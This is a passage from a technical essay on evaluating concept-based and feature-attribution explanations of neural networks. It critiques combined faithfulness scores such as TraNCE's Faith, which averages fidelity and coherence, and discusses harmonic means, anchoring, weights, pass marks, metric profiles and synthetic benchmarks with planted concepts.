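Akpudo and colleagues argue that each part can make up for the other's weaknesses. They also expect an average to be less sensitive to fluctuations in either part. They hope it will reduce the need for people to judge concepts by eye.

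They add a rule for interpreting the two parts. An explanation with high coherence is acceptable even when its fidelity is low, because it is imperfect in a consistent way. Low coherence is unacceptable, however high the fidelity.

This rule treats fidelity and coherence differently, but the formula gives them equal weight. An explanation with a fidelity of 0.9 and a coherence of 0.3 has a Faith score of 0.6, and so does one with a fidelity of 0.3 and a coherence of 0.9. The rule rejects the first and accepts the second, so a reader can't apply it from the score alone. The paper also sets no thresholds for "high" and "low".

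### The TraNCE results

Akpudo and colleagues used six networks pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNeXt-101, two wide ResNets and InceptionV3. They trained one autoencoder per class on the activations of a late layer and extracted 32 concepts for each class. They compared TraNCE with other methods on ResNet-50 and InceptionV3, using four classes: Australian Kelpie (a breed of dog), Chihuahua, macaw and eagle. The concept-based methods scored as follows for the Kelpie on ResNet-50.

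| Method | Fidelity | Coherence | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 91.1% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| ICE (non-negative factorisation) | 95.2% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| ICE (principal component analysis) | 97.4% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| CRAFT | 97.6% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| TraNCE | 97.9% | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Coherence hardly affects the ranking. Across both networks and all four classes, the five methods' coherence lies between 98.0% and 100.0%, while their fidelity ranges from 86.3% to 99.2%. Averaging fidelity with coherence therefore moves every score about halfway to 100% and roughly halves the gaps between methods. ACE is 6.8 points behind TraNCE on fidelity but only 3.9 behind on Faith. ICE with non-negative factorisation has a relative error of 4.8%, more than twice TraNCE's 2.1%, but their Faith scores of 97.4% and 98.9% obscure this difference.

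Across the eight combinations of network and class, Faith puts 77 of the 80 pairs of methods in the same order as fidelity. It breaks two ties in fidelity, both between CRAFT and the version of ICE that uses principal component analysis, and it reverses one pair. For eagles on ResNet-50, CRAFT has the higher fidelity (98.6% against 98.2%), but TraNCE has the higher Faith score (99.1% against 99.0%).

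TraNCE has the highest Faith score in five of the eight combinations, by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Those leads are too small to mean much. For the Kelpie on ResNet-50, the paper gives TraNCE a Faith score of 98.9% in this comparison, 98.2% in a later table and 96.9% next to an example image. The "±3%" attached to the 96.9% appears to be half the difference between the score's two parts (99.9% and 94%), not the variation between repeated runs. The same calculation reproduces the "±" on the paper's three other examples.

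Coherence does separate the concept methods from some heatmap methods. Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, has a fidelity of 90.8% on the Kelpie, almost the same as ACE's, but a coherence of only 28.6%. However, a heatmap makes no prediction, so Akpudo and colleagues had to compare its activations with the network's logits. They concede that comparing TraNCE with heatmaps may be futile.

Some entries in the tables must be wrong. For ResNet-50, ACE and SHAP have identical figures in three of the four classes. They differ on the Kelpie, where ACE's coherence is 98.8% and SHAP's is 27.9%, so the repeated figures probably belong to ACE. For InceptionV3, two methods that score individual pixels each have a Faith score of 95.8% in one class, but the score should be the average of 82.5% and 89.1% for one method and of 88.8% and 84.6% for the other. In the later table of TraNCE's own results,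 macaws and tiger cats have the same Faith scores on all six networks. The errors in the comparison tables don't affect the figures for ICE, CRAFT and TraNCE, but the SHAP rows are too unreliable to quote.

A deeper problem is that fidelity and coherence use the same surrogate. TraNCE's decoder is a small neural network, and its layer sizes imply about 2.6 million weights for ResNet-50. Kumar and Ahuja's objection to trained decoders therefore applies to both halves of the Faith score, and averaging them doesn't remove it. ICE and CRAFT score much worse on SURF, which has no decoder, than they do here.

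### Distorted images and duplicate concepts

Akpudo and colleagues also tested TraNCE on images distorted by three levels of random noise, three levels of warping, and rotations of 45, 90 and 180 degrees. Noise lowered the Faith scores. Warping lowered them by less than 5%, although it made some concepts ambiguous and attached some example images to the wrong concepts. Rotation made little difference. They conclude that TraNCE passes the check and reflects the network's logic.

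But a faithful explanation's score shouldn't fall here. If noise makes the network mistake a Chihuahua for a muffin, the explanation should reproduce the mistake, and its fidelity should stay high. Distorting the images changes the network's behaviour but doesn't establish how faithful the explanation should be. Kumar and Ahuja's randomisation check is more informative because it damages the explanation without changing the network.

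The warping result shows that concepts can get visibly worse while Faith barely changes. Another of the paper's experiments supports this. Akpudo and colleagues counted how many of the 32 concepts stood out from the rest, using a threshold on how much the concepts' weights varied. Between 15 and 24 did, depending on the network and class. They describe the others as duplicated, ambiguous or complex, and note that these did not affect the Faith scores. For "cassette" on ResNet-50, 17 of the 32 concepts fell short of the threshold and the Faith score was 97.5%. A reader would find that explanation hard to understand despite its high score.

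### A reversed explanation beats a close one

In the worked example, with the images in their original order, the explanation that reverses the model's scores (D) gets a better Faith score than the one that is off by 1 on each image (A). The table also shows three other ways to combine the measures. The last two columns replace coherence with ordinary correlation and count a negative correlation as zero.

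| | Fidelity | Coherence | Faith | Harmonic mean | Correlation, at least 0 | Mean with correlation | Minimum with correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (close) | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| B (half scale) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| D (reversed) | 0.43 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

D's Faith score comes from its coherence of 1, which is that high because coherence ignores the sign of a relationship. Using the harmonic mean (twice the product of the parts divided by their sum) moves D below A but leaves B on top. Replacing coherence with the correlation makes a much larger difference than changing the formula, and D then comes last by a wide margin.

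Faith also depends on the order of the images, because coherence does. The other two ways of splitting the four images into segments raise A's coherence to 0.8 and 1, and its Faith score to 0.83 and 0.93. Renaming the image files could therefore move A from last place to first.

The coherence of the constant explanation C is undefined because its scores never vary. If an evaluator counts it as zero, C's Faith score is 0.36, the lowest of the four. If the software skips missing values and averages the rest, C's score is its fidelity of 0.71, which is higher than A's. Anyone who publishes a combined score has to state how they handle undefined parts.

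### Compensation

An average lets a good result on one measure make up for a bad result on another, a property known as compensation. This is harmless when the measures are interchangeable, but it is a problem when an explanation needs to do well on all of them.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, chose a rule under which a high score on one measure compensates less for a low score on another. They studied graph neural networks, which classify things made of connected parts, such as molecules. An explanation there is a piece of the graph that supposedly determined the prediction, and it should be both sufficient and necessary for that prediction.

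They write Suf for the average change in the model's output when the rest of the graph changes, and Nec for the average change when the explanation itself changes. A good explanation has a low Suf and a high Nec. They convert both to a scale on which higher is better, then take the harmonic mean:

$$s = e^{-\text{Suf}}, \qquad n = 1 - e^{-\text{Nec}}, \qquad \text{Faith} = \frac{2sn}{s+n}.$$

This score shares its name with Akpudo and colleagues' score but is otherwise unrelated. Suppose an explanation consists of the entire graph. There is nothing outside it to change, so $s$ is 1. If most of the graph is irrelevant to the prediction, $n$ might be 0.1. The ordinary average would be 0.55, which looks acceptable, but the harmonic mean is 0.18.

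If the change in output is the change in the predicted label's probability, it can't exceed 1, so the conversion limits $n$ to at most $1 - e^{-1}$, or 0.63, and $s$ to at least 0.37. A perfect explanation would then score 2 × 0.63/1.63 = 0.77, and a reader who assumes that the scale ends at 1 would think it had a serious fault.

A careful rule for combining measures also can't fix a measure that fails to detect a fault. Azzolin and colleagues proved that common measures of necessity are unaffected by irrelevant edges (connections between parts of the graph) in an explanation. In one experiment, they enlarged the explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. One common measure rose from 18% to 21%, although the explanations had become much less selective. Their own version, which always deletes the same number of edges, fell from 54% to 34%.

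Taking the minimum is the strictest rule because it allows no compensation between measures. With the correlation in place of coherence, it ranks A, B and D in a sensible order. But it ignores every measure except the lowest. Two explanations with a fidelity of 0.5 get the same score even if one has a correlation of 0.5 and the other a correlation of 1.

### Anchors, weights and pass marks

Combining two measures assumes that a point on one is worth a point on the other, and this is rarely true of raw scores. A fidelity of 0.71 is what the constant explanation gets in the worked example, so it represents no achievement, whereas a correlation of 0.71 would be well above chance. Evaluators can make the scales more comparable by *anchoring* each part, which means setting 0 at the score of a worthless explanation and 1 at the score of a perfect one:

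$$\text{anchored score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{worthless}}{\text{perfect} - \text{worthless}}.$$

If the worthless explanation is C, the anchored fidelity is 0.5 for A, −0.75 for B and −1 for D. Coherence also needs an anchor. With two segments, unrelated scores have an average coherence of 0.5, so A's coherence of 0.5 has an anchored value of 0. Averaging the anchored values gives 0.25 for A, 0.13 for B and 0 for D. Anchoring puts A first without changing the rule, but A's coherence is still too noisy to mean much on four images.

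Anchoring could change how the TraNCE tables look. If a constant explanation had a fidelity of 90% for the Kelpie class, which is possible because one class's logits often vary little, ACE's anchored fidelity would be 0.11 and TraNCE's would be 0.79. The paper reports no such baseline, so readers can't tell how much of a 91% fidelity is due to the concepts.

The ranking also depends on the weights. Faith weights fidelity and coherence equally, but the argument for combining them doesn't imply that the weights should be equal. In the worked example, A overtakes D when fidelity's weight rises from 50% to 54%, and overtakes B at 59%. A researcher who set the weight after seeing the results could choose which method ranks first. Equal weights may also not give the two measures equal influence, because the one that varies more has more effect on the ranking. This is why coherence had so little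 influence in the TraNCE comparison.

An evaluator can avoid weights by setting a pass mark for each part and rejecting any explanation that falls below one of them. This is closer to Akpudo and colleagues' reading rule than their own formula is. If the pass mark for the correlation is 0.8, A and B pass, while C and D fail (C because it has no correlation). Fidelity then separates A, whose numbers a reader can use directly, from B, whose numbers need rescaling first. However, a pass mark exaggerates small differences around it, since 0.79 fails and 0.81 passes.

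### When averaging is the wrong operation

Averaging measures of faithfulness makes sense if they all measure the same quantity, because their errors may partly cancel. Shanklin and colleagues help to decide whether they do. They distinguish disagreement about what faithfulness is, disagreement about how to make a shared idea of it precise, and measurement error. They trace most of the disagreement to the point made earlier, that "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model. If they are right, the measures don't estimate a single quantity, and their average has no clear meaning.

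To support this, they rewrote eight published measures in a common form. Each measure compares the original input with altered inputs, uses a rule to evaluate the model's response to each alteration, and combines the results into a number. All eight use the model's scores on the original and altered inputs to assess accuracy, but they are based on different assumptions about what the explanation means. In some, its numbers are treated as forecasts of how far the score will move. In others, it is treated as a list of features that the prediction depends on, or of features that are enough to support the prediction.

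All eight apply to explanations of single predictions, so the argument extends to global concept-based explanations by analogy, though the analogy is close. Someone who gives the explanation "ears 2, snout 1" may be making any of three claims, which completeness, a deletion test and SURF each check separately, and can be right about one and wrong about another.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that how an explanation will be used must determine which claim to test. Their example is US credit-refusal notices. The illustration published with the Wells Fargo procedure compares the applicant with a reference at a favourable level (the 75th percentile) on every factor. They prefer a reference close to the approval line, because the notice should explain why this application fell short of approval. The law's official interpretation supports this by suggesting a comparison with applicants at or slightly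 above the passing score.

They find it harder to settle how to treat factors that act together. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination, while late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The bank's procedure splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting late payments or inquiries would. But the notice would give an applicant whose credit use was misreported no reason to check it.

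Averaging the two ways of counting gives credit history and credit use 3 each, the average of 2 and 4. Late payments also get 3, so three factors tie for two places in the notice. Someone has to decide whether the notice should divide responsibility among the factors or point to useful corrections, and Shanklin and colleagues leave that question open.

### One score or a profile

The alternative to a single score is a profile, which reports each measure separately. For example, neither of the two systems in *ConceptSMILE*'s audit of retinal photographs was best on every measure. MedSAM located concepts more accurately and had the highest surrogate fidelity, with an $R^2$ of 0.85, while the vision-language model had higher faithfulness for blood vessels and was more stable after some of the added marks. Averaging the measures would have ranked one system above the other and hidden these differences.

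A profile is also useful to people with different needs. Subhash and colleagues contrast a patient who wants to know what to change to reduce the risk of heart disease with a scientist looking for protein interactions. The patient needs a short list without false entries, because acting on one would waste effort. The scientist can use expertise to weed out false entries, so may accept them in return for missing fewer real ones, and will spend longer reading. Subhash and colleagues also recommend checking whether a property such as fidelity is equally good across groups of inputs, since an overall average hides any differences. For a classifier, this means reporting results for the worst classes along with the mean.

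A single score is still useful to an evaluator who has to choose the number of concepts for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes and can't study 1,000 profiles. A profile also lets authors emphasise whichever measure favours their method, and they have many to choose from, since the review by Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the existing metrics into 41 groups. A combined score prevents this selection only if its authors fix the formula before they see the results.

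For most published comparisons, the profile is the better choice, with a combined score added if a decision requires one. The profile should include the score of a constant or random explanation on the same images, the variation over repeated runs, and the settings of each measure. Settings matter because they can change which network ranks higher. Azzolin and colleagues ranked three graph networks by the sufficiency of their explanations, and the order depended on which changes they permitted to the rest of the graph. One network scored 81% to a rival's 78% with one set of permitted changes, but 82% to 84% with another. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, but they also proved that the choice of permitted changes can shift a score by as much as its whole range. They warn that a bank could mislead customers by choosing favourable settings and not disclosing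 them. Shanklin and colleagues add that a report should justify its choices as well as list them.

### Testing a score on cases with a known order

An evaluator can test a combined score as Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF, by damaging an explanation on purpose and checking whether its score falls. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, damaged explanations of models for tabular data by known amounts and checked whether six metrics ranked the intact version above the damaged one. Two kinds of established metric failed. Infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues also studied, did not reliably detect shuffled explanations. Metrics of complexity and sparseness, which reward explanations that concentrate importance on a few features, ranked the damaged version higher.

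FACE reports the Gini index, a measure of sparseness, alongside its deletion and insertion scores. Because sparseness fails as a measure of faithfulness, a combined score that included the Gini index could reward a wrong explanation for being sparse.

Selbæk and Hammer had to smooth some explanations to turn them into predictions, and the smoothing might have produced good predictions by itself. As a control, they smoothed the model's own outputs without using any explanation. This control did worse than every explanation method, so smoothing alone did not account for the results. Evaluators of TraNCE could run a similar control by training its decoder on meaningless concept scores.

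A stronger test uses data in which researchers have planted the right answer. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) generated images from 16 abstract patterns, placed at random positions and sizes on a tiled background. Each of the three invented classes has two rules, and each rule mentions eight of the patterns. Planted data can also go wrong. In this benchmark, changing one setting of the generator altered the test images as well as the training images, and the number of test images in one class that followed the class's first rule rose from 33 to 62 out of 100.

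A network may not use a concept planted in the data, because it may learn a shortcut that gives the same labels. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) deals with this by measuring each feature's effect on the model directly. The study used images with eight pairs of opposite features, such as red and green rectangles, controlled how strongly each feature correlated with a label, and compared its method's concept importances with the measured effects. For two pairs, the concept names expected to matter were not significantly important. For outlined and filled shapes, for instance, "loops" and "spots" mattered instead of "empty" and "filled". An evaluator who penalises an explanation for not using the planted name may therefore be penalising a correct one.

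Other benchmarks suit other parts of a combined score. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) provides pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, so an evaluator can check that the matching concept responds in the expected direction and the other concepts don't respond. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) provides data generators for concept bottleneck models. Researchers can vary the concepts and the quality of their labels to find out whether a failure comes from the model's design or from the data.

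For language models, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit causal models of how a text comes about. The researchers change one concept, such as a person's gender or experience, trace the effects through the causal model, and have a language model write the altered text. The resulting change in the explained model's output is a reference effect for that concept. They tested many explanation methods on five models and found substantial room for improvement.

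An evaluator can combine these ideas to test any combined score:

1. Write down what readers will use the explanation for, and fix the formula, weights and pass marks before computing any scores.
2. Choose a network for which the right explanation is known, either because someone built it by hand or because interventions have confirmed which planted concepts it uses.
3. Start from the right explanation and add one fault at a time, in increasing amounts. For example, shrink the importances, swap them between concepts, replace a concept with one that usually appears alongside it, or randomise the concept directions.
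4. Compute the combined score and each of its parts for every version, with several random seeds, and include a constant explanation.
5. Count how often the score ranks the less damaged version higher, separately for each kind of fault. Guessing would be right half the time. Leave out pairs whose order depends on the use.
6. Make changes that shouldn't matter, such as shuffling the images or adding a constant to every logit, and check that the score stays the same.

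The worked example is too small for a real test, but it shows how the steps work. If we add a perfect explanation to A, B and D, it should score higher than all three, and A and B should both score higher than D. The order of A and B depends on whether readers need the scale, so we leave that pair out. The Faith score ranks four of the five remaining pairs correctly but puts D above A. It also fails the last step, because shuffling the images changes A's score.

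The version with the correlation ranks all five pairs correctly, but the gap is small for the network that recognises cattle by the cow. The right explanation, "cow", scores 1. The wrong one, "grass", has a fidelity of 0.973 and a correlation of 0.96, so its mean is 0.97 and its minimum is 0.96. Without the two photographs of cows on a beach, the two explanations would tie. No formula based on fidelity and correlation can widen the gap by much.

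Adding a deletion test distinguishes the "grass" explanation from the "cow" explanation. Painting over the grass leaves the cattle logit unchanged, while painting over the cow lowers it by 8, as the "cow" explanation implies. The test scores each explanation by the share of its predicted fall that occurs, so "grass" gets 0 and "cow" gets 1. For "grass", the mean of the three parts is then 0.64 and the minimum is 0.
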